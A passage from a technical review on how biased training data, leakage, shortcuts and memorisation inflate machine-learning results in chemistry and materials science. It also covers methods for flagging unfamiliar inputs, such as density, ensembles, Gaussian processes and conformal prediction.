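Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on 467 reactions from these notebooks and another on 370 of the random reactions, with the same 37 amines in both. The notebook data included failures, so any difference between the models came from which experiments people had chosen to run, not from which results they had published. They tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines, and 41 of these reactions succeeded.

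| Measure | Trained on chemists' choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |

Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, so the model trained on chemists' choices had learned little. In all 23 reactions where the two models disagreed, that model predicted failure and the other predicted success. Sixteen of those reactions succeeded.

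The comparison favours the random training set in one respect, because the team also generated the test reactions at random. The model trained on chemists' choices might have outperformed the other in a test on conditions near pH 8. The team then tried to make new compounds from predictions on which the models disagreed. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on chemists' choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 attempts against 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one worked for each amine. The broader, random training set was therefore more useful for finding new compounds, although it did not make every prediction more reliable.

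### Yields from papers, robots and company notebooks

In high-throughput experimentation, robots run hundreds or thousands of small reactions in parallel, varying the ingredients systematically and recording failures as well as successes. Models predict yields from such data very well. *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields* (Liu, Moroz and Isayev, 2023) tested whether the same methods work on published reactions.

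One study collected 41,239 amide couplings from Reaxys. These reactions join an acid to an amine, and medicinal chemists use them very often. All the reactions used the same small family of activating reagents, which removed one source of variation. The study tested linear models, kernel methods, ensembles of decision trees and neural networks on predicting yield. The best result, an average of four networks with different inputs, had an R² of 0.395. Its average error was 13.4 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for always predicting the mean yield. On 4,608 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions run by robots, several of the same methods had an R² above 0.9.

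The datasets in that comparison differ in reaction type as well as source. Saebi, Nan and colleagues (2023) kept the reaction type the same by comparing the robots' Buchwald–Hartwig data with 781 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions from AstraZeneca's notebooks. The table shows two methods that both teams used. Yield-BERT, a language model that takes reactions as text, was also one of the three published models in the Suzuki study.

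| Data | Reactions | Random forest, R² | Yield-BERT, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amide couplings from papers | 41,239 | 0.378 | 0.181 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig, robots | 4,608 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig, company notebooks | 781 | 0.266 | −0.006 |

No product formed in 39.9% of the notebook reactions, so a lack of failed reactions in the data can't explain the poor result. Random variation in yields does not seem to explain it either. When Saebi and colleagues added random noise of up to 15 points to the notebook yields, the original and altered values agreed with an R² of 0.91, far above any model's score. But only 35 entries were repeats, so the estimate of the noise is rough.

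Coverage is a better explanation. The notebook reactions used 340 ring compounds, 260 amines, 24 ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), 15 bases and 15 solvents. These can be combined in about 480 million ways, and the models were trained on fewer than 800 of them. The robots' reactions formed only five different products and covered most of the possible combinations of a short list of ingredients. When the robots' data are split at random, each ingredient in the test set therefore appears many times in the training set. Saebi and colleagues replaced the chemical descriptions with one-hot encoding, which contains no chemical information, and still got an R² of 0.83. Much of the high score thus comes from filling in missing combinations of familiar ingredients, which takes no knowledge of why the molecules react.

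Liu and colleagues looked for other causes of the poor results on amides, including reactivity cliffs, where similar molecules give very different yields, and disagreement between reports of the same reaction. Removing both kinds of case raised the best R² only to 0.457. Adding the recorded time, temperature and solvent raised the random forest's score from 0.378 to 0.389. Adding artificial failed reactions gave no significant improvement, probably because invented failures contain no information about where real reactions fail.

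### Tens of thousands of text-mined recipes

Recipes for inorganic materials have the same problem on a larger scale. Between 2016 and 2019, Wenhao Sun worked on text-mining recipes in Gerbrand Ceder's group, which collected 31,782 recipes for reactions between solid powders. *Dataset of Solution-based Inorganic Materials Synthesis Recipes Extracted from the Scientific Literature* (Wang, Kononova and colleagues, 2021) describes another 35,675 recipes the group released, for reactions in solution. The group hoped to train models that could guide chemists in making new materials. Sun and David later concluded that models fitted to these recipes would be of limited use for that purpose, though Sun noted that his former co-authors do not necessarily agree.

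The recipes cover less of chemistry than their number suggests. The solid-state recipes involve 4,855 sets of elements, and 7% of the sets in the solution data account for 80% of those recipes. Oxides make up 91.5% of the solid-state recipes. Chemists know of compounds in 532 systems that combine two metals with sulfur, but the dataset has recipes for only 72 of those systems. Sulfides are important for batteries and solar cells, and stability calculations are a poor guide to which ones can be made. In one study that Sun and David cite, chemists tried to make 24 predicted sulfides and selenides, 14 of which should have been stable, and none of the sulfides formed.

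Even a large set of recipes for one material may contain little variety. The dataset has 237 recipes for the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and related compounds, and 80% of them use barium carbonate as the barium source. The reactions take 54 hours on average, often with repeated grinding and reheating. Sun and his collaborators made the superconductor in 25 minutes using barium peroxide instead. Chemists have a reason to avoid the peroxide, since it slowly reacts with air and becomes hard to weigh accurately. But a model trained to predict the usual ingredient would be unlikely to suggest it.

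The recipes are also incomplete. In a sample of 100 paragraphs describing solid-state synthesis, 30 did not give all the starting materials and products, so a human expert could not have reconstructed the reaction either. The software identified chemical compositions with an F1 score of 93%, but its score for complete recipes was 51%. Extraction also took a lot of labour, including several afternoons when about 40 group members labelled sentences together. Sun and David expected language models to reduce that labour, but faster extraction can't recover failed experiments that nobody wrote down.

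Models trained on the recipes do predict what chemists have done. One recommender matched published starting materials 82% of the time within five suggestions, and needed fewer suggestions than a baseline that lists the most common ones. Predictions of heating temperature reached an R² of 0.5 to 0.6, and predictions of reaction time about 0.3. The most useful input for temperature was the melting point of the starting materials, which agrees with Tammann's rule that solids react above about a third to a half of their melting points. Chemists already use this rule to choose temperatures, so the model may have learned their reasoning rather than the best temperature. Chemists also run many reactions for 24 hours because that is convenient.

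Sun and David did not test such models' recipes in a laboratory, so they have shown more about what the data lack than about how badly the recipes would perform. Researchers still train synthesis models on text-mined collections, as *CondMSP* (2026) describes.

The collection was most useful when people read its strangest entries. Sun looked for recipes with unusual starting materials, reasoning that chemists use these only after the simple approach has failed. One such recipe was for Sr₂FeMoO₆, which chemists normally make by heating powders containing strontium, iron and molybdenum together. Solids react where two grains touch, so only two of the powders react at a time. Strontium oxide reacts much more strongly with molybdenum oxide than with iron oxide, so SrMoO₄ forms first. This uses up 93% of the energy that drives the whole reaction, and the last step then stalls. The unusual recipe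 combined strontium with iron first, which uses only about 25% of the energy, and added molybdenum afterwards. It produced the pure material after two hours of final heating.

Sun's team found about 20 recipes that follow this pattern, then used a robotic laboratory to make 35 known oxides by both the new route and the standard one. The new route often did better. Some of the most effective intermediates, such as LiPO₃, do not appear in the text-mined recipes. The rule does not reliably predict the first reaction in sulfides or metal alloys. Twenty recipes among more than 30,000 would hardly affect a fitted model, but they were enough for people who knew some thermodynamics to form a hypothesis and test it.

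### Datasets built for prediction

Beker, Jia, Sun and their colleagues made similar recommendations to run experiments that chemists would not normally choose and to record every result. Some researchers instead try to correct for bias in the published data. *Positivity is All You Need (PAYN)* (2025) does this for yields using positive-unlabelled learning, which treats unreported cases as unknown instead of as failures. Beker and colleagues had tried this kind of correction when predicting solvents, but it did not improve their results.

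New experiments have produced better results. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction*, a 2025 workshop paper from the company Molecule.one, describes robotic experiments involving 30,000 products, more than four times as many as in the largest previous public dataset. Across three types of reaction, the company's models ranked a successful reaction above a failed one 70% to 86% of the time for starting molecules absent from the training data. For one type, the company used up to 100,000 reactions to study how performance depends on the amount of data.

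The company also asked chemists with doctorates to choose which Suzuki couplings were most likely to work. When the selections included half of all the reactions that would succeed (a recall of 50%), 87.1% of the model's choices worked, compared with 60.8% of the chemists' (their precision). To obtain 50 successes, a laboratory would need to run about 57 reactions if it followed the model and about 82 if it followed the chemists. This is a large practical gain on the same reaction for which Beker and colleagues found so little benefit, but the tasks were different. Molecule.one's model predicts whether a given coupling will work, while the networks trained on published data had to choose the best conditions. Molecule.one's model was also trained on the company's own experiments, so the result does not show how well it would do in another laboratory.

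Models trained on robotic data can be hard to apply to ordinary laboratory work. *Intermediate Knowledge Enhanced the Performance of Amide Coupling Yield Prediction Model* combined high-throughput data with information about the short-lived molecule that forms partway through the reaction. The model's predictions were within 5% of the reported yield for only 18 of 88 reactions from the literature. That is a strict criterion because yields vary so much between laboratories. The model could correctly rank two similar reactions by yield when the difference was large.

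Recording failures also helps little if the label is a poor measure of the chemistry. Chemists usually report the isolated yield, the amount of product left after purification. If one reaction converts 90% of the starting material but loses half the product in purification, and another converts 50% and loses a tenth, both have an isolated yield of 45%. Ryabukhin (2026) studied a dataset with varied molecules, a common procedure and many failures, which is close to what the critics had asked for. Models of different designs predicted isolated yield about equally well, and most of the large errors came from technical problems or failures in the workflow. He concluded that isolated yield is an unreliable measure of how readily molecules react.

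One alternative is to predict only whether the reaction works. Boiko (2026) compares that approach with yield prediction on about 4,000 products of the Biginelli reaction, which combines three starting materials in one step. The chemical supplier Enamine had made all the products with one standard procedure. Robotic experiments can also avoid the problem by measuring the product before purification.

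The strongest recent evidence from outside Molecule.one is a study from the drug company Roche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,000 of Roche's high-throughput reactions on complex molecules and published the data. They observe that machine learning is often unsuitable for choosing conditions because relevant data are too few or too poor, and that people's choices bias high-throughput experiments too. They instead used a simpler method, the z-score, which is (y − μ)/σ, where y is a result and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the results it is compared with. If most conditions give a difficult molecule a yield of about 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a yield of 30% scores +2. On an easy molecule with an average of 70% and the same standard deviation,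 a yield of 60% scores −1. Ranking conditions by raw yield would favour those that chemists happened to try on easy molecules, and z-scores like these correct for that without a trained model.

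## High test scores obtained for the wrong reasons

The networks that recommended solvents for Suzuki couplings could score well by matching chemists' habits, without learning which solvent works best. Other faults raise a test score without making the model more useful. Information about the test cases may reach the model during training, which is known as leakage. The model may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label within one dataset but isn't its scientific cause. Or it may mostly reproduce memorised examples, which works as long as the test cases resemble them. A check that exposes one of these faults can miss the others.

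### Leakage across the sciences

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) compiled reviews that had found leakage in 294 published papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review.

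These counts include only papers that somebody checked, so they don't give a rate for science as a whole. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says the total is probably a vast underestimate. Most of the fields on the list are medical, which the article attributes to medical researchers checking one another's work more often.

Leakage can account for a model's entire advantage. Four papers on predicting civil wars reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method. One paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs. The other three filled in missing values using the training and test data together, or reused data prepared that way. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

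### Choosing inputs before splitting the data

Suppose a chemist has 50 molecules whose labels are pure noise, and 10,000 random descriptors for each molecule. The descriptor that best matches the labels will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with them by chance. If the chemist selects that descriptor using all 50 molecules and then splits the data, the chance correlation also appears in the test molecules, and the model appears to predict noise. Selecting the descriptor using only the training molecules avoids this, because its correlation with the test labels is then zero on average.

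*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how much such mistakes change accuracy on eight small datasets with three types of model. Choosing inputs on the full dataset raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 percentage points. Target encoding, which replaces a category such as the name of a solvent with the average label of its members, raised it by 2.21 points. Computing those averages on the full dataset puts test labels into the inputs. Having duplicates in both the training and test sets added 1.18 points. Rescaling the inputs or filling in missing values on the full dataset changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

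The effects varied widely around these averages. Choosing inputs too early had no effect on a breast cancer dataset, but it raised the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by 5 points on a small artificial dataset. The civil war papers also show that filling in missing values can do serious harm, though it did almost none in these eight datasets.

A simple check for this kind of leakage is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. A procedure that chooses its inputs using all the data will still appear to work, when it should score no better than chance. Shuffling won't reveal duplicates, because it usually gives two copies of a molecule unrelated labels.

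### Duplicates in drug-discovery benchmarks

Duplicates often enter when researchers train on one public database and test on another. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) compared ChEMBL, a database of measured drug activity, with DUD-E, a test set that mixes molecules known to bind a protein (binders) with decoys presumed not to. On average over ten proteins, half of the binders in DUD-E were also in the ChEMBL training data, compared with 0.08% of the decoys. For the liver enzyme CYP3A4, a lookup table that labelled every molecule in the training data as a binder would find 99.1% of the binders and wrongly include 0.16% of the decoys. For two other proteins, the overlap was below 4%. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a test set designed to replace DUD-E, where a baseline that only memorises outperformed deep networks.

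*Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* (Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber, 2026) checked 51 configurations of drug-discovery datasets. Most had at least one molecule on both sides of the split, but usually only a few. The highest overlap was 4.95%, in a dataset on how fast liver cells clear a drug. In datasets that pair drugs with proteins, individual drugs and proteins often recurred, but at most 0.174% of exact drug-protein pairs did.

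To measure the effect of duplicates, Schuh and colleagues copied test molecules and their labels into the training data. Copying the entire test set, the highest level they tested, raised the AUC by an average of 0.177. Exact duplicates at the rates they found in real benchmarks should therefore inflate scores much less.

Schuh and colleagues then asked whether such flaws change which model ranks first. They trained several models on 28 datasets, kept the predictions fixed, and rescored them on different selections of test molecules. About 59% of the test molecules were free of flaws and had no close relative in the training data. When they scored only those molecules, the original leader stayed first in 23 of the 28 datasets, so duplicates rarely explained its lead.

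Rankings were less stable on other selections. When selections included more molecules identical or very similar to training molecules, the original leader's chance of ranking first fell below one half in 15 datasets. But random selections of the same size also changed the rankings, so part of this instability comes from small test sets. The effect was clearer for selections with more molecules that had contradictory labels. These selections were possible in 14 datasets, and the leader's chance of staying first fell below one half in 12 of them.

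Schuh and colleagues also compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. It averaged 0.33 on the selections with contradictory labels, so about a third of the pairs had swapped places. The team trained the models itself, and they were mostly ensembles of decision trees, so these results don't show how published rankings would change.

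### Corrected positions on public leaderboards

*An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined the top three models from each of 22 leaderboards for properties such as absorption and toxicity, ten different models in all. Only three passed every check, and several failed because the published code was missing or would not run.

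Two models by the same developer had a coding error. A function split the full dataset again before the developer tuned the models' settings, so the tuning data included test molecules. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the error, one model dropped from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

A third model, MiniMol, ranked first on seven leaderboards. Its developers had tried to remove every test molecule from its pretraining data by matching SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. The matching missed molecules that were written slightly differently in the two datasets. The drug danazol, for example, appeared in the test data with its three-dimensional arrangement specified and in the pretraining data without it. The audit eliminated MiniMol because of this overlap before retesting its performance, so it didn't measure how much of the model's score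 was undeserved.

Koleiev and colleagues also deliberately misused the test sets to choose the inputs and settings of their own models, and compared these with models they had tuned properly. The properly tuned models reached the top three on two leaderboards, and those tuned on the test sets did so on ten. Small gains were often enough to raise a model's rank. On a test of passage through gut cells, a 6% lower error moved the model from seventh place to second. Some of the team work for Receptor.AI, which develops competing models, but others can easily verify the coding error and the missed duplicates.

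### Shortcuts through authors, journals and dates

Removing every duplicate does not remove shortcuts, because a shortcut can be a real pattern in both the training and test data. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) describes one in a benchmark where a model must pick from a list of candidates the molecule that produced a mass spectrum. If the correct molecule's SMILES string follows different conventions from the other candidates' strings, a model can pick it out without using the spectrum. The study found evaluation problems, including leakage and programming errors, in at least 17 of 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark.

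*Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) tested for a less obvious shortcut, in which a model infers from a material's composition who made it and when, and predicts the property from that. This could work because research groups specialise in certain materials and a field's reported results tend to improve over time, partly due to publication bias. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

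For each of five tasks, Jablonka trained three models on the same data:

- a direct model, which predicts the property from a chemical description of the material
- a metadata model, which predicts the authors, journal and year of publication from the same description
- a proxy model, which predicts the property from the metadata model's output alone

In testing, the proxy model received only predicted metadata, not the real authors or dates. All three models used LightGBM, a boosted decision tree method, with default settings. Jablonka randomly divided the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn.

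| Task | Entries | Result of the proxy model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a perovskite solar cell is in the top 10% for efficiency | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 for the direct model |
| Whether a metal–organic framework is in the top 10% for heat stability | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 for the direct model |
| Whether a metal–organic framework survives removal of its solvent | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655, below the direct model |
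| Emission wavelength of molecules for light-emitting diodes | 2,119 | Error between those of the direct model and a constant guess |
| Battery capacity | 33,701 | No better than always predicting the mean |

The metadata models did better than chance in every task. For the light-emitting molecules, the model predicted the correct author from among the 1,000 most prolific about 55% of the time. Jablonka regards the battery result as evidence that such shortcuts are not inevitable and depend on how people assembled the dataset.

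### What an accuracy of 0.90 means in a top-10% task

The two most striking results are weaker than they look, because the proxy models do little or no better than a model that always predicts "no". Since 90% of the materials fall outside the top 10%, such a model has an accuracy of about 0.90. The proxy models clearly beat Jablonka's baseline, but that baseline was a random guesser that predicts "yes" 10% of the time, which is right in only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

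The accuracy figures don't prove that the models learned nothing, either. Among 1,000 materials, 100 are in the top tenth. A model that finds 40 of these and wrongly includes 40 others is right 900 times (40 + 860), as is a model that always answers "no" and finds none. The near-tie for perovskites could therefore mean that both models had learned something useful or that neither had.

Jablonka acknowledges that the results depend on the choice of measure, and his appendix compares the models on others. For heat stability, the proxy model's success shrinks or disappears under a different measure, or when the task is to predict the decomposition temperature itself. For perovskites, the size of the effect also varies with the measure. Solvent removal is stronger evidence of a shortcut, even though its headline figure is lower. The proxy model beat the simple baselines on every measure and came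 close to the direct model on precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. These findings and the result for light-emitting molecules better support the claim that some datasets contain a moderate shortcut than the claim that metadata can replace chemistry.

A successful proxy model would not show that the direct model relies on authorship, because the predicted author is calculated from the chemical description and may only summarise the chemistry. Suppose one group makes mostly zirconium-based frameworks, which are often stable because zirconium binds strongly to oxygen. Predicting that this group made a framework then gives much the same information as knowing that it contains zirconium, so the proxy model succeeds for a sound chemical reason. Jablonka allows for this, arguing that a good score cannot show whether a model has learned chemistry or a shortcut when the proxy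 model does about as well. He recommends tests that hold out whole research groups or later years.

Holding out a research group's data removes that group's speciality from the training data, so a lower score may reflect unfamiliar chemistry rather than the loss of a shortcut. Comparing similar materials made by several groups would be a cleaner test, because the author could change while the chemistry stayed nearly the same.

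### Memorisation in models of drug binding

Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule, or ligand, bound to it. AlphaFold3 is the best known. On one benchmark, it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested whether this accuracy extends to unfamiliar cases. They collected 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold3 and three similar models (Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). They sorted the complexes by how similar each was to its closest match in the training data.

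Their similarity score is the fraction of the binding pocket that two complexes share, multiplied by how closely their ligands overlap in position, shape and chemical features. If two complexes share 90% of the pocket but their ligands overlap by only 40%, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 36 on a scale of 0 to 100. A high score requires both a similar pocket and a similar pose, which is the way the ligand is positioned in the pocket.

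All four models became less accurate as similarity decreased. The trend held for binding pockets of different sizes, and when the team kept only one representative from each cluster of related complexes. In complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the closest training example shared more than 80% of the pocket on average, so the models seem to have trouble mainly with new poses in familiar pockets rather than with finding the pocket.

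More training data of the same kind did not help with unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 was trained on almost two more years of structures than Boltz-1, which added over 25,000 entries. This made more of the test cases familiar, but Boltz-2 did not seem to generalise any better to the rest. Accuracy was somewhat better for ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as natural cofactors that occur in many different proteins. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore think a shortage of varied examples is one cause of the memorisation.

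### Altering the binding site

Sorting test cases by their similarity to the training data shows where a model fails, but unfamiliar cases might also be harder for other reasons. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) instead changes the cause of binding and checks whether the predictions change too. It starts with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaces all the amino acids that touch ATP.

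One version of the test replaced the amino acids in CDK2's ATP-binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the contacts that hold ATP in place. Another used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, and a third used amino acids with properties unlike the originals. With glycine, all four models still placed ATP the same way. With phenylalanine, some predictions shifted, but two models left ATP entirely inside the pocket, and several structures had overlapping atoms. Three of the four models also barely reacted to the changes in a complex that, unlike CDK2 with ATP, was not in the training data.

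The team then repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold3. For the original proteins, 78% of high-confidence predictions were within 2 Å of the measured pose. After the changes, 42% to 52% still were, depending on the version. AlphaFold3 therefore changed the pose in a substantial minority of cases, but more often it kept the pose even though the physical basis for it was gone.

Nobody measured whether the altered proteins still bind their ligands. A co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere, and an emptied pocket is a reasonable guess, so the glycine version is the weakest evidence. The phenylalanine version is more convincing because two atoms cannot occupy the same space. The team also changed a ligand, adding methyl groups to a sugar to disrupt its bonds with a protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, while Boltz-1 kept it close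 to the original site even after the last.

### Where binding models still work well

These models can still be useful despite memorisation. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* (2025) found that they generally outperform conventional docking, which searches for a good fit using approximate physics, though new binding poses remain difficult to predict. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) tested them on 489 structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a viral protein. AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of the correct position in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with 80% for a docking program. They did well even on ligands unlike those in their training data.

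This is compatible with the results of Škrinjar and colleagues, because their measure depends on the pocket and pose, and a chemically new ligand can still sit in the pocket much like a familiar one. *MIRAGE* (2026) similarly found that the accuracy of predictions of how strongly ligands bind depended on how familiar the protein's family was, with no significant effect of the ligand's similarity to known ones. The Mac1 study covers a single protein, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar families.

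A nearest-neighbour model is a useful check on high test scores because it can only copy answers from similar known cases. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, describes this check on BALLROOM, a benchmark in which models predict which of two ligands binds more strongly. Boltz-2 scored higher than conventional docking programs, but a nearest-neighbour model trained on the same public data scored higher still. This shows that a model can score well on this benchmark by copying alone, although it doesn't prove that Boltz-2 works that way.

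### Matching the split to the fault and the claim

If the data contain no duplicates, a random split is enough to catch a model that has only memorised its training labels, but other faults require different checks.

| Fault | Check that can expose it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate molecules | Comparing standardised structures across the split | Comparing SMILES text |
| Inputs or settings chosen on test data | Repeating every choice within the training data | Removing duplicates |
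| Shortcut through a research group | Holding out all of the group's materials | Random split |
| Shortcut through trends over time | Training on earlier data and testing on later data | Random split |
| Memorised binding poses | Sorting by pocket and pose, or altering the pocket | Splitting by date alone |

The last row shows why complexes released after the training cutoff could still be easy. Scientists keep publishing new structures of well-studied proteins with similar ligands, so a later date does not guarantee a new case. Common similarity limits also miss some of these cases. Proteins that share less than 40% of their sequence are usually counted as new, but Škrinjar and colleagues found closely matching pockets and poses among them. The tests that left out one element had the same weakness, because most of the held-out materials resembled the training data.

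A harder split can also underestimate how well a model will perform in use, as Riebesell and colleagues argued in the case of crystals. Medicinal chemists spend much of their time on small variations of one promising molecule, and the training data of a model for that work will contain close relatives of every new candidate. Schuh and colleagues therefore treat testing on close relatives as a legitimate test of local prediction, but as weak evidence about new kinds of molecule.

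Reporting the error separately for each level of similarity to the training data serves both purposes. If a fraction w_b of the deployment data falls in similarity band b, where the mean absolute error is e_b, the expected error is Σ w_b e_b. Suppose a model's error is 0.4 log units on close relatives of its training molecules and 0.9 on unfamiliar ones. The expected error is then 0.45 for a project in which 90% of the candidates are close relatives, and 0.85 for a search in which only 10% are. The estimate holds only if the test cases in each band are representative of the new ones.

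Shortcuts can be acceptable for similar reasons. If solar cells from certain laboratories have reliably been more efficient, a model that has learned this pattern can fill in missing efficiencies in the same collection of papers. Jablonka accepts this use, as long as nobody presents the score as evidence that the model has learned chemistry. The model would be a poor guide to which cell to make next, because copying an expert laboratory's typical composition does not reproduce its skill in making cells.

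## Whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs

A scientist can use a model's known error at each level of similarity only if they can tell how similar a new molecule or crystal is to the training data. Its label is unknown, so any warning has to come from the input and the model. A reliable warning would make extrapolation much less dangerous, because a laboratory could discard the flagged predictions or check them by experiment. A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs within which tests have shown its predictions to be reliable enough for a stated use.

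### Distance and density

The most direct check is whether the new case lies near the training data in the model's representation. The convex hull of the training data is a poor boundary because it can include regions with no data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training points arranged in a circle around an empty middle. Distance to the nearest training point avoids that mistake, but it does not distinguish a case near one stray training point from a case surrounded by hundreds.

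Density takes the number of neighbours into account. Schultz and colleagues rescale every input to the same spread, place a small bump on each training point and add up the bumps. If ρ(x) is the total at a new case and ρ_max the highest total at any training point, the dissimilarity is

d = 1 − ρ(x) / ρ_max.

The value of d is 0 for a case in the most crowded region and 1 for a case that no bump reaches. Li and colleagues used a similar density to sort their held-out elements.

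An estimate of training-data density becomes uninformative when there are very many input variables, because almost every case is then far from every other. It also does not use the labels. A molecule next to an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes a large change in activity, can have hundreds of close neighbours and still get a bad prediction.

### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

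An ensemble is a set of models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the models' predictions, and the standard deviation of those predictions serves as an error bar.

Suppose the training data are eleven exact points on y = x², at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each of five decision trees learns from eleven points drawn at random with replacement, so it has about a 65% chance of including the point at x = 1. A fully grown tree gives every input from 1 upwards the label of the largest x in its sample. A typical result would be:

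| | At x = 1 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Tree 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| True value | 1.00 | 9.00 |

The error bar is reasonable at x = 1. At x = 3 it is the same, but the error is nearly ninety times as large. Adding more trees would not help, because they all predict a constant value beyond the data. Disagreement between models estimates only the variance component of squared error, not the noise or squared bias. Networks of rectified linear units would disagree somewhat more at x = 3, since each continues along its own straight line, but their predictions would all be near 5.

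Ensemble error bars can still be good close to the data, especially after calibration. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, trained random forests on 33 properties and rescaled the spread of the trees to match the errors seen in cross-validation. Rescaling raised the average slope of actual against predicted error from 0.76 to 0.94, where 1 is ideal. But such a rescaling multiplies the spread by one constant and adds another, so in the example x = 1 and x = 3 would still get the same error bar.

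### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process, the kernel-based model that followed Carbone's sine wave, supplies its own uncertainty. In the notation used for its prediction, the variance at a new point x* is

k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

With one noise-free training point and a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, the predictive variance is 1 − k(x*, x₁)². In the earlier example, the prediction was one full period away from the only training point. The fading kernel gave a correlation of about one millionth, so the variance is almost exactly 1, its value before any data arrived, which is a sensible warning. The periodic kernel gave a correlation of 1, so the variance is 0. That is justified if the function really repeats, but the variance is still 0 if it doesn't and the prediction is wrong.

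The training labels y do not appear in the variance formula, so for a fixed kernel the variance stays the same even if the labels contradict the assumed smoothness. Refitting the kernel to the labels helps, but only with mismatches that appear in regions with training data.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any model, however poor. The user sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in training and records the model's absolute error on each. For a permitted failure rate α, let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval around a new prediction ŷ then satisfies

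P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 such calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Random draws from one database meet this condition, but a new family of compounds doesn't because its members arrive together at the end, so the earlier errors give no guarantee about theirs.

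The ALIGNN network had a mean error of 0.022 eV per atom on a random test set. No more than a tenth of those errors can have exceeded 0.22 eV per atom, or the mean would have been higher, so a 90% interval calibrated on similar data would have extended at most about 0.22 eV per atom either side of the prediction. On alloys newly added to the Materials Project, the network's mean error was 0.297 eV per atom, which is larger than that limit.

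Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If 90% of candidates are common compounds with 95% coverage and the rest are rare ones with 45%, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. A chemist interested in the rare compounds would get intervals that miss the true value 55% of the time. When only the inputs have shifted, giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones can restore the guarantee. This requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, and it gives infinitely wide intervals where there are no calibration cases.

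### Detectors tested on graph networks

Image-recognition researchers have developed many detectors for unfamiliar inputs that score a trained network's internal representation without retraining it. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 of these on networks that predict properties of crystals. They combined five properties, four graph networks and 15 ways of dividing the crystals into two groups, such as by whether they contain oxygen or have cubic symmetry. Dropping groups that were too small left 264 combinations. In each, the network trained on most of the larger group, and the detectors had to distinguish unused members of that group from members of the smaller one.

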